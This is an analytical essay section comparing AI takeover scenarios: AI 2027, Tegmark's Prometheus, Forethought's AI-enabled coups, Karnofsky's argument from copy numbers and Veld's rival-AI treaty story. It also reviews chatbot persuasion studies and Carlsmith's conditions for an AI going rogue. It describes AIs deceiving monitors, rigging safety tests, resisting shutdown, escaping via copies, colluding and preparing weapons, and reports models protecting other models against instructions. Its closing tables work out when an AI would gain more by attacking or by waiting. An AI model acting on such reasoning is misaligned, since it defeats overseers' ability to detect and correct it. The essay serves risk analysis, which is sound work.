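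By the end of 2028, Agent-5 is advising almost every ambitious person in the country, and it gives the chief and his allies slightly better help than everyone else. One of those allies wins the presidential election and appoints the chief as a special adviser. The chief gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to himself. He could probably stage a coup, but he doesn't need to. The scenario compares him to a shogun, one of the military rulers who governed Japan while an emperor kept the throne.

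Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that no AI takes over first. The scenario assumes that one company is far ahead and that its chief executive wants power. It also assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has. The AI Futures Project admits that these last two assumptions are hard to reconcile. A developer that cannot check an AI's goals has little reason to be sure they are the ones it intended.

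### If the AI acts for itself

Both stories have human winners. According to the scenario, the company chief's story would look basically the same from the outside if the AI were misaligned. He would think he was using the AI until it turned on him. To go ahead sensibly, he would need to be extremely confident that the AI was loyal, even though he could not inspect whether it was.

A misaligned AI makes the plot easier in one way, because nobody has to solve alignment first. But the AI loses the help of someone who deliberately gives it control. The chief uses his authority to remove the monitoring, whereas an AI acting alone would have to deceive its monitors, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, or find a person willing to help. An ambitious executive would be an ideal partner, because he would hide the AI's activities from everyone else, believing they served him.

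Tegmark's Omegas worry a great deal about losing control of their AI, Prometheus, so they keep it off the internet and refuse to sell computer games it has written, in case the software helps it escape. They employ human engineers because they do not trust it with robots. These precautions might well stop Prometheus from escaping, but they leave it free to influence events. It writes the business plan, selects the candidates and recommends whom to bribe, and the Omegas treat it as a perfect source of advice. A misaligned Prometheus could have pursued its own goals through that advice without leaving its server room. Tegmark (2017) includes a later section called "Prometheus Takes Over the World".

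It would be hard to tell whether the leader or the AI was in charge until they disagreed. A loyal AI would then obey the leader, but a misaligned one would have reason to avoid open disagreement for as long as it needed the leader. Soldiers and officials obey a president because of the office, and many would stop if they learned that the orders came from an AI. To rule securely, the AI would have to replace them with machines it controlled, so political capture would probably lead to handed-over power. A human dictator has less need to replace them, because people can knowingly go on obeying him.

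### What carries over from coups by people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed study of how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Until now, anyone who took power has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Forethought argues that AIs much more capable than today's could remove the need for their cooperation, and identifies three risk factors.

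| Risk factor | How a person could use it | What carries over to a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| AIs openly loyal to one leader | They replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order | Most of it. The people who could refuse have gone, and the AIs need only stop obeying the leader |
| AIs with secret loyalties | They seem to serve an institution but work for somebody else | Nearly all of it. The AIs serve their own goals, and nobody has to plant those goals |
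| Exclusive access to powerful AI | A small group has much better strategy, persuasion and hacking than anyone else | Part of it. The AI always has its own abilities, but it needs other people to lack an equally capable AI they can trust |

Forethought uses the term "secret loyalty" for an AI that, like a human spy, appears to work for its employer while advancing another person's interests. Building one into a prominent model today would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. It would become much easier once AIs did most of a developer's research. A chief executive could then order them to do the work, and each generation of AIs could pass the loyalty on to the next. An army might carefully test the AI it was buying and still miss a loyalty introduced several generations earlier.

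An AI with a planted loyalty closely resembles a misaligned one, but the evidence available to auditors differs. A person who plants a loyalty may leave traces in the training data, the code or the company's records, which is why Forethought wants auditors to see all of these. If a goal emerged by accident, there would be no tampering to trace, so auditors would have to find the goal in the AI itself or in its behaviour.

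Forethought also considers coup plotters whose AIs only pretend to be loyal. It thinks such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AIs took power for themselves. Plotters would be less likely to use AIs that were obviously misaligned, so any misaligned AIs they did use would probably be good at hiding it.

In one of Forethought's examples, a head of state takes over without robot soldiers. He puts all advanced AI under a new government agency and keeps the best of it for himself. It helps his party win landslides, and he uses it to watch the population and take opponents to court. Eventually he dissolves the legislature. A president who always followed an AI's advice could take the same steps without having planned to. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein told Executive Functions that even the AI of the next three to five years could greatly increase an American president's control over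 the executive branch. Concentrating control in one person also increases what an AI gains by capturing that person.

Like Westover, Forethought argues that rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all other countries, and that whoever had seized that country could then effectively control the others too.

### How well chatbots change political opinions

The published experiments on persuasion are mainly relevant to the electoral variants. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues, talked for an average of nine minutes to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no such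 conversation.

The average chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They contacted some participants again a month after the participants had talked to GPT-4o, and between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

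Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains from scale were small. Using ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points to the average effect. At that rate, doubling the effect would take roughly 800,000 times as much computing power. Changes made after initial training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence.

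Many of these claims were wrong. Across the study, a fact-checking model rated 81% of the chatbots' 466,769 claims as accurate. With the most persuasive combination, nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information and 78% with other instructions. But the falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

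In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change which candidate people preferred and how they intended to vote. The experiments covered the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts referendum on psychedelic drugs. According to a summary of the paper, the conversations had three to five rounds and usually moved people further than political advertising does. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Chatbots moved supporters of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris towards the other candidate. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may differ in real campaigns.

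The models in the British study date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be more persuasive. But nobody knows how many people would spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot without being paid.

### From changing an opinion to capturing a state

A rough calculation shows how far these effects could go in an election. Suppose every point of opinion became a point of votes, which is generous, and 40% of the average 9.4-point effect lasted until polling day. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation, the candidate's share would rise by

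0.05 × 9.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.2 percentage points.

In a two-candidate race, each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two, so this could reverse a result closer than about 0.4 points. If half of all voters had the conversation, it could reverse a result closer than about 3.8 points. That would be enough to decide many close elections, but not to produce Tegmark's landslides in one country after another. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, and an AI that controlled the news could reach people in other ways, but the experiments tested neither.

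An AI could not easily keep a monopoly on this kind of persuasion, because its opponents would have chatbots too. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, and it was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Two sides with similar chatbots might largely cancel each other out.

Winning the election would not by itself give the AI control of the state. Its candidate would face courts, a legislature, civil servants and another election a few years later, and might decide once in office that the AI was no longer useful. The AI would need to control events for years after the election, whereas the experiments measured the effects of one conversation and checked again about a month later.

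These experiments provide even less evidence about how an AI might capture a leader who is already in office. A president's trust in an AI would depend on months of advice that turned out well, and nobody has run an experiment like that. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy would also be different. A chatbot that gets three claims in ten wrong may never talk to the same voter again, but a president's staff would soon notice an adviser that unreliable. An AI trying to make a leader depend on it would have to be right nearly all the time and deceive only on the few decisions most important to its goals.

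### AI ministers and candidates

Albania already has an AI with the title of minister, called Diella. A state agency built it as a chatbot using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later gave it ministerial rank, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Its official purpose is to fight corruption in public contracts. The September 2025 decree on Prime Minister Edi Rama's cabinet made him legally responsible for creating and running the virtual minister.

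A year later, investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that developed Diella, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. On 25 September 2026, Rama defended the project at the United Nations General Assembly. He said Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

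Diella's position is almost the reverse of political capture in Westover's variant, where an AI makes the decisions for a human puppet in office. Diella holds the title, but people control it. The immediate danger is that somebody might use a supposedly neutral machine to disguise a human decision. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. The same question would apply to a misaligned AI in office, and it would be easier to answer if the country were already used to asking it about people.

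Several AIs have also run for office, though always with a human's name on the ballot. *Synthetic political actors* (Malý, Sandri and Barberà, 2026) compared ten AI candidates and parties in eight countries. Most were small projects by artists or technology entrepreneurs. The table gives some of their results.

| AI candidate | Role of the human | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Steve, United Kingdom | Steve Endacott stood, with an AI copy of himself to answer voters | 179 votes, last of 8 |
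| VIC, United States | Victor Miller stood for mayor as the AI's legal stand-in | 327 votes, fourth of 6 |
| AI Mayor, Japan | Michihito Matsuda stood for governor of Tokyo on behalf of an AI-centred party | 2,761 votes, 17th of 56 |
| Leader Lars, Denmark | Organisers tried to register a party with a chatbot as leader | Too few signatures to reach the ballot |
| AI Anno, Japan | Takahiro Anno stood for governor of Tokyo and used an AI copy of himself to reach voters | 154,638 votes, fifth of 56 |

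Anno's party, Team Mirai, won a seat in Japan's upper house in 2025 and 11 seats in the lower house in 2026. It is the only one of the ten projects with seats in a national parliament. Malý and colleagues classify Anno's AI as an extension of a human leader, who remains in control. Voters supported a politician who uses AI to listen to them, which is very different from electing an AI.

### Does public distrust protect anyone?

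The poor results of AI candidates match public polling. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll a month earlier, reported by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An AI that openly asked these voters for power would struggle to get it.

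People may be more willing to accept AI in government than those polls suggest, since the polls did not ask about it. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. It also describes a 2024 study in which more than 60% of participants would accept a system that gave AI a quarter of the say and politicians the rest. People who dislike the speed of AI development can still accept a limited role for AI in government, particularly if they dislike their politicians more.

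More seriously, an AI might not need the public's consent. In Tegmark's scenario, voters have never heard of Prometheus, and in the company chief's, they elect a human president who appoints a human adviser. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gains political influence through the officials who consult it. A small group of leaders could come to depend on an AI while most of the country distrusted it.

Distrust would still have some effect. If a newspaper revealed that a president did whatever an AI recommended, opponents would use it in the next campaign, and the president's own party might object. But fear of scandal would also give the president a reason to hide how much advice came from the AI, which would help a misaligned AI stay unnoticed. Even if the president disclosed all of the advice, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the president agreed with the AI or had stopped making decisions, and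 a president can lawfully follow the same adviser's recommendation every time.

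## Takeover by many AIs: Karnofsky's argument and a scenario with rival AIs

Most takeover stories depend on a single AI far more capable than any human, but two cases do not. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, argued that AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Steven Veld describes several superhuman AIs with different goals, none of which is in charge.

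### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky asks whether AIs would win if they worked together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would want to. Winning means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes each AI can do roughly anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, about as well as a skilled person.

Training such an AI would cost far more than running one copy of it. A developer with enough computing power to train it could therefore run an enormous number of copies. Karnofsky's estimate, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, uses three quantities:

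- *T*, the arithmetic operations needed to train the AI: 10³⁰
- *r*, the operations per second needed to run one copy: 10¹⁴
- *s*, the seconds in a year: about 3.15 × 10⁷

The number of copies that the training computation could run for a year is

*T* / (*r* × *s*) = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 317 million.

This agrees with Karnofsky's text, which gives "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He compares the total to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and it comes to 6% with his figure of about 5 billion people. The comparison leaves out that a copy running around the clock would work about four times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week.

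A reader asked whether a developer that had rented its computers would have money left to run copies of its AI. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded the project when it was speculative would surely put in as much again after it had succeeded.

The result is very sensitive to the running cost, which nobody knows. The table changes only that assumption.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies running for a year | Compared with the working-age population |
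|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3.2 billion | 62% |
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky's figure) | 317 million | 6% |
| 10¹⁵ (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10¹⁶ | 3.2 million | 0.06% |

Karnofsky assumed that running the AI would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, but he also chose a low figure for training, because he wanted to describe an AI that might arrive by about 2036. He says that her central figures for both would give even more copies, at a later date. The more computing power it takes to train a human-level AI, the more its developer will have for running copies once it is trained.

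According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the computation needed to run a human-level AI fell that fast, it would take at most a year to move up a row in the table.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tried a different method in October 2025. It compared the amount of text that GPT-5 produced each day with the amount a person would need to think through to do the same work. It estimated that GPT-5 could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million, but only on tasks that GPT-5 was able to do. Karnofsky's figure for running each AI would give about 1.2 million workers on the same hardware, which is within that range. Seven million more workers would have little effect on the world economy, but the leading AI developers employed only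 about 10,000 people, so AIs could outnumber human AI researchers long before they came close to outnumbering everyone else.

People of working age would outnumber even 317 million copies by about sixteen to one, so Karnofsky's argument depends on the number of copies growing. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research that let the same computers run more copies. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the danger as a feedback loop. If doubling the number of AIs let them double their own efficiency, their number would double again, and so on. The loop would slow down if each doubling in number produced a smaller improvement than the last.

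### Bodies, rivals and warnings

These AIs have no bodies, but Karnofsky argues that they could recruit people, operate machines remotely and make money online. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, and argues that we would be right to worry about them.

Unlike people on another planet, who would have their own power stations, the AIs would run in data centres that humans own and could switch off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder. He says the AIs would first need somewhere safe from shutdown, which they might get through human allies or by deceiving the company that runs them. One critic adds that the AIs' research would still depend on slow physical work, and that nobody knows how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrive within a year.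 The lack of bodies would therefore not prevent a takeover, but it would probably slow it down and leave the AIs dependent on people in the meantime.

A second objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this does not help if the AIs have goals different from ours and are willing to cooperate against us, because then only the AIs' combined strength relative to ours matters. This is true, but it assumes that the AIs would cooperate, which is the point in dispute. When a reader asked why they would, he said there was no clear answer, though similar training might well give them similar goals. By July 2025 he was giving the problem more weight. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from the difficulty of coordinating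 AIs at different companies.

The third objection is that people would notice warning signs and act. Karnofsky responds by comparing an AI takeover to a revolution. Signs of trouble usually come first, but people go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader pointed out that humans could also unite quickly, since almost all of them would lose from an AI takeover. Revolutions also often fail because governments take the signs seriously. Still, Karnofsky predicted in 2022 that AIs would cause trouble in scattered incidents and that the world would go on using them. That describes 2026 fairly well, since developers kept releasing new models after the summer's break-ins.

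There might also be no signs. Karnofsky suggested in 2025 that an AI's best strategy could be to behave perfectly and wait, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a newer model with other goals might replace it first, and Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. If the AI acted early, as U3 does in Clymer's story, and failed, the attempt would warn people.

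Karnofsky's argument relies mostly on handed-over power, because people create the AIs, build the economy around them and perhaps let them operate weapons. If the AIs then developed weapons in a hidden base, it would also involve the covert-weapons pathway. The argument does not require political capture or new technology that people could not defend against. Enough AIs could take over without being superintelligent, but only if the copies share a purpose.

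### Veld's scenario: three AIs and a treaty

Veld starts from *AI 2027* and makes two large changes. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only one month behind, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. In his comments on the scenario, Kokotajlo admits that the original slowdown ending was flawed in that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". Veld also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and the AIs more persuasive.

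| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Veld's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's lead over American rivals | Three to nine months | One month |
| Response to the leaked memo about Agent-4 | A committee votes to keep using it | The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down |
| Aligned AI among the leaders | None | Elara-3, built by Elaris Labs |
| Outcome for people | Nearly everyone dies | People keep the Earth and a quarter of space |

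Close competition pushes the companies to release their AIs early, because they need the revenue. In the spring of 2027, NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's software to make it faster, knowing the risk, and four patients die. People protest, Congress requires companies to submit their models for government testing, and NeuroMorph more than doubles the share of its computing power devoted to safety. One reader doubted that four deaths would have this effect and guessed that it would take about 10,000.

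In October a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts cannot settle the matter but judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, and the president decides that this is enough to act on.

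That decision is easier than the one in *AI 2027* because the United States has another AI nearly as good. But the same competition gives Agent-4 places to escape to. It has already secretly helped a copy of itself reach DeepCent in China, whose own misaligned AI, later called Deep-2, becomes its ally. More copies survive elsewhere, and in November Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments. It says the Americans shut it down for refusing to help them dominate the world.

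The United States responds by threatening sanctions and making a generous offer. Countries that allow inspections of their data centres can share 15% of America's AI computing power and use Elara-3, and close allies get votes on some major decisions. Many countries accept, but more than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4 because they have no comparable AI of their own and fear depending on the Americans. Some put Agent-4 in charge of weapons. Agent-4 also secretly begins preparing biological weapons.

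In December Iran attacks an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten nuclear war if American AI development continues. The United States retaliates only against Iran's drones. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a war that would cripple human defences, but now propose a deal to Elara-3 instead. Deep-2 would get half of space and Agent-4 a quarter. Elara-3 would look after the remaining quarter, and the Earth, on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the offer to the White House, which accepts. Other governments hear only about a treaty to control AI.

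The treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for several months. The three AIs then design Consensus-1, which enforces both the treaty and the secret deal. People eventually settle other planets under a world government led by the United States. China's leaders find out too late that their own AI betrayed them, and they lose power.

The terms of the deal look odd because Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three quarters of space, though they had put their chance of taking over by force at only 10%. If they cared only about their expected share, any offer above a tenth would have been better for them than fighting. If the United States would have won everything had they failed, it gives up a 90% chance of the whole for a certain 25%. Veld explains that the two AIs ask for more than is fair and get it because Elara-3 hates the thought of a war and is as cautious as the people it represents.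 Kokotajlo thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war.

Whether this counts as an AI takeover depends on whose interests matter. Americans keep an AI that works for them, but nobody can take back the rest of space or overrule Consensus-1. The scenario uses three of the four pathways. Governments hand military power to Agent-4, which also secretly prepares known kinds of weapons, and Deep-2 gains influence in Beijing through leaders who trust it. In the end, the AIs secure their share by negotiating, which doesn't fit any of the four pathways. The closest is handed-over power, since governments agree to let Consensus-1 run on most of the world's AI chips without knowing everything it is for.

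### Do rival AIs check one another?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single winner would have a 90% chance of being misaligned, whereas about a tenth of the AIs in a large population would be aligned. People might also gain influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do. They acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill people as bystanders.

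With few developers, the benefit is smaller. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of aligning their AI, the chance of at least one aligned AI would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI would be 99.9%. The developers' failures may not be independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If the same training method misled all three developers, the chance of an aligned AI would fall back towards 10%.

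Racing may also make each developer less careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a single unhurried developer would have a 50% chance of building an aligned AI, and that competition would cut this to 20% for each of three rivals. The chance that at least one rival succeeded would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, which is no better than with the single developer. The chance of at least one misaligned AI would rise from 50% to 99%.

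An aligned AI can help only if it survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI attacks its rivals as soon as it can. The attack succeeds if preparing it takes less time than the first AI's lead plus the time a rival needs to build a defence. If an attack took five months to prepare and a defence took three, a rival one month behind would be ready in time, but a rival three months behind would not. Veld's narrow lead therefore matters a great deal, but if an attack takes less time to prepare than a defence, even the closest rival loses.

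The model leaves out the possibility that the AIs might bargain instead of fighting. They would not need to be loyal to each other to do this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that two AIs that could each get more of what they want by cooperating at our expense would have good reason to do so. Cooperation is especially likely between copies of one AI, which share its goals, so it is a greater worry for Karnofsky's population than for Veld's rivals. Some people have proposed setting misaligned AIs to watch one another, reasoning that AIs with strange goals would be no more loyal to each other than to us. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* describes this idea in order to argue against it, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* predicts that such AIs would search hard for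 ways to collude.

There is a little evidence from existing systems. Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which AI models tended to protect other models, even against instructions. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human concern for others. If so, some AIs could side with each other without calculating any advantage, but a tendency in staged tests is far from a joint plan. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AIs can also learn to collude in markets because it is profitable, without their developers intending it.

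Competition could still keep people alive when every AI is misaligned. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) suggests that an AI might block an attempt to exterminate humanity if it thought a rival would gain more from the extermination, or might be too busy with its rivals to focus on humans. But survival is a low standard, since many AIs can compete fiercely while humans as a group have no power, as Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022).

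The table shows how the likely result depends on the AIs' goals and on whether they can make deals that hold.

| | The AIs can make reliable deals | The AIs cannot make reliable deals |
|---|---|---|
| All the leading AIs are misaligned | They divide the world and leave people out, as in *AI 2027* | They may expose or fight one another, which could give people time or kill them |
| At least one leading AI is aligned | People get a share, as in Veld's scenario | The side with more resources probably wins, unless attacking is much easier than defending |

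Competition among AIs helps people most when an aligned AI is among the strongest and people can tell which one it is. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic about this case, and thinks that if several responsible companies had most of the resources, their AIs could detect and counter the rogue ones. Veld adds that an aligned AI has the advantage of telling the truth, since false stories contain inconsistencies. But misaligned AIs can break laws and cause harm without permission, so a small minority of them could still win wherever attack is easier than defence.

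If all the leading AIs are misaligned, people have to hope that the AIs cannot trust one another. This is a weak safeguard, because more capable AIs would probably be better at checking each other's promises. Sometimes they would not need to check. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 cooperate for months with no way to enforce their agreement, because neither can win alone.

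## What the AI needs from people and institutions in each story

An AI starts with no soldiers, factories or legal authority, so it must get these from people or do without them. The table uses *AI 2027* for handed-over power, Clymer's story for covert weapons and "AGI Ruin" for novel technology. For political capture it uses the company chief's story, changed so that the AI is misaligned instead of loyal to him.

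| Pathway | Institution the AI must influence | How it gains influence | What it receives | Last moment to stop it | Visible warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handed-over power | Its developer, then the government and the army | Excellent work and advice, and fear of a rival country | Control of research, factories and weapons | December 2027, two and a half years before the attack | A leaked memo from worried researchers; officials who consult the AI for hours a day; weapons that no person controls |
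| Covert weapons | Its developer, then companies that it sets up | False safety results, wages and a plausible medical purpose | Computing power, money and laboratory work | Early 2026, before the weapon exists | Faked results in training; accusations from rival AIs; a break-in at another developer |
| Novel technology | Its developer and perhaps a few laboratories | People help without knowing what they are working for | A little laboratory work | Before the developer runs an AI this capable | Possibly none |
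| Political capture | A head of government and a few advisers | Help in winning elections, then reliable advice | The lawful powers of the state | No date given; probably before loyalists replace the independent advisers | A leader who always follows the same advice; a merger of rival AI projects |

In every pathway, the last chance to stop the AI comes before anyone sees an attack. The public also has very little time to act on the signs. In *AI 2027*, a newspaper reports on the memo only about two months before the point of no return.

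### Trust inside the developer

In most of the stories, the first failure happens when someone at the developer relies on a safety check that does not work. Tegmark's Omega Team is an exception, because its members distrust their AI and confine it, though they still follow its advice. The scenario in "AGI Ruin" requires almost no trust, since the developer only has to run a sufficiently capable AI.

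This common beginning is partly unavoidable, because an AI runs first on its developer's computers and in any story has to get past the people there. But the beginning also resembles what developers plan to do. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AIs a growing part in safety work. She said that progress slows down if people check everything these AIs produce, but that people give the AIs the power to take over if they stop checking.

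The developers in the stories make different mistakes. Clymer's OpenEye never sees reliable evidence, because its AI rigs the experiments. A test that the AI could not fake might have saved the company. The committee in *AI 2027* sees evidence of misalignment and decides to take the risk, so a better test would have helped only if it had changed the members' minds.

### How many people have to cooperate

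Of the four stories, handed-over power needs consent from the widest range of people. Company leaders, generals, regulators and factory workers all have to go along with it, but nobody has to keep a secret. They only have to believe that the AI is safe, or that refusing would be more dangerous.

Political capture may need only a leader and a few aides. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile. President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote that March, up from 36% in 1970, and the army overthrew him six months later. The coup shows that popularity does not protect a government whose army turns against it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the Chilean generals already had soldiers who obeyed them, and an AI adviser would have none until a government gave it some.

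To build weapons covertly, the AI needs helpers who do not understand what they are doing. Suppose, for illustration, that each helper independently has a 1% chance of working out the plan and telling the authorities. The chance that nobody does is 0.99ⁿ for *n* helpers, which is 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand. The AI therefore has to keep the project small or divide the work so finely that each person sees almost nothing suspicious. It also needs money to pay the helpers, and those payments leave records.

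A takeover through novel technology could need the fewest people, perhaps only the staff of a few laboratories, provided the work does not take years of experiments.

### Carlsmith's conditions

Even an AI that could get this help might not want to use it for a takeover. In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its developer did not intend:

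- Agency: the AI makes plans, acts on them consistently, and considers plans that involve going rogue.
- Motivation: it cares about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- Incentives: going rogue looks better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet roughly the first two conditions, because customers want assistants that can carry out long projects. He is less sure about incentives. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, steal and then live under a false name abroad.

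Carlsmith describes the incentives in words. If they simply add up, the AI goes rogue when

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

where

- *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds;
- *A* (ambition) is how much the AI values the power it would gain;
- *I* (inhibition) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there;
- *F* (failure aversion) is how bad a failed attempt would be for it;
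- *B* is the value of its best alternative, such as continuing to do its job.

The left side is the expected value of the attempt, the average of success and failure weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the employee has a 50% chance of success and, using invented numbers, values the money at 10, her discomfort about lying and stealing at −3, failure at −6 and her present job at 1. The theft is worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.5 to her, which is less than her job, so she doesn't steal. Without scruples she would value it at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 and would steal. Her scruples are enough to stop her only because the theft is also risky. If she were certain to succeed, it would be worth 7 to her even with them.

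According to Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic arguments assume an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, because the chance of success, *p*, is close to 1. The AI's inhibitions hardly matter either, because it can choose a method it doesn't object to. Even a slight preference for having taken over is enough to motivate it. In one of Nick Bostrom's examples, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The plan would be much less attractive to the AI if the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the paperclip destroyed.

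Weaker AIs face harder choices. Carlsmith points out in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that an AI might prefer a dozen paperclips now to a small chance of sharing in a takeover later. Inhibitions also matter more when an AI has only one way to take over. An AI with a strong objection to killing would have trouble using covert weapons, but it might accept command of an army if a government offered it.

### When an AI would rather wait

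An AI that does want to take over still has to choose when. Let *G* stand for *A* − *I*, the net value of success. Waiting is better than attacking now if

(1 − *q*)[*p*₂*G* − (1 − *p*₂)*F*] − *qE* > *p*₁*G* − (1 − *p*₁)*F*

where *p*₁ is the probability of success now and *p*₂ the probability later. The symbol *q* is the probability that somebody exposes, replaces or overtakes the AI while it waits, and *E* is how bad that would be for it. The formula leaves out anything the AI gains from its ordinary work in the meantime, which would favour waiting.

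The next table applies this to Agent-5, the patient AI in *AI 2027*, and U3, the hurried one in Clymer's story. All the numbers are invented. For both AIs, *G* is 100, and *F* and *E* are each 50.

| | Agent-5 | U3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success now (*p*₁) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Chance of success later (*p*₂) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Chance of exposure or defeat while waiting (*q*) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Expected value of attacking now | 40 | 55 |
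| Expected value of waiting | 91 | 21 |

Agent-5 should wait and U3 should attack, mainly because they differ in *q*, the risk of exposure or defeat. If Agent-5 faced U3's 50% risk, waiting would be worth only 24 to it, and it should attack too.

U3 should wait if its risk of exposure while waiting is below 26%. This threshold is the same as in the simpler calculation for Clymer's story because exposure and a failed attack are equally bad for U3 here. If exposure did U3 no harm beyond the lost opportunity, the threshold would rise to 41%. Harsh treatment of an AI that people catch early could therefore make other AIs act sooner. A longer wait helps people only if they use it to find the AI, because the AI's chance of success rises in the meantime.

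Patience also requires the AI to care about the distant future. Agent-5 waits for more than two years, but Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want AIs to do end too soon for large-scale power-seeking to be useful. An AI that cared only about finishing today's work would have no reason to attempt a takeover or wait for one.

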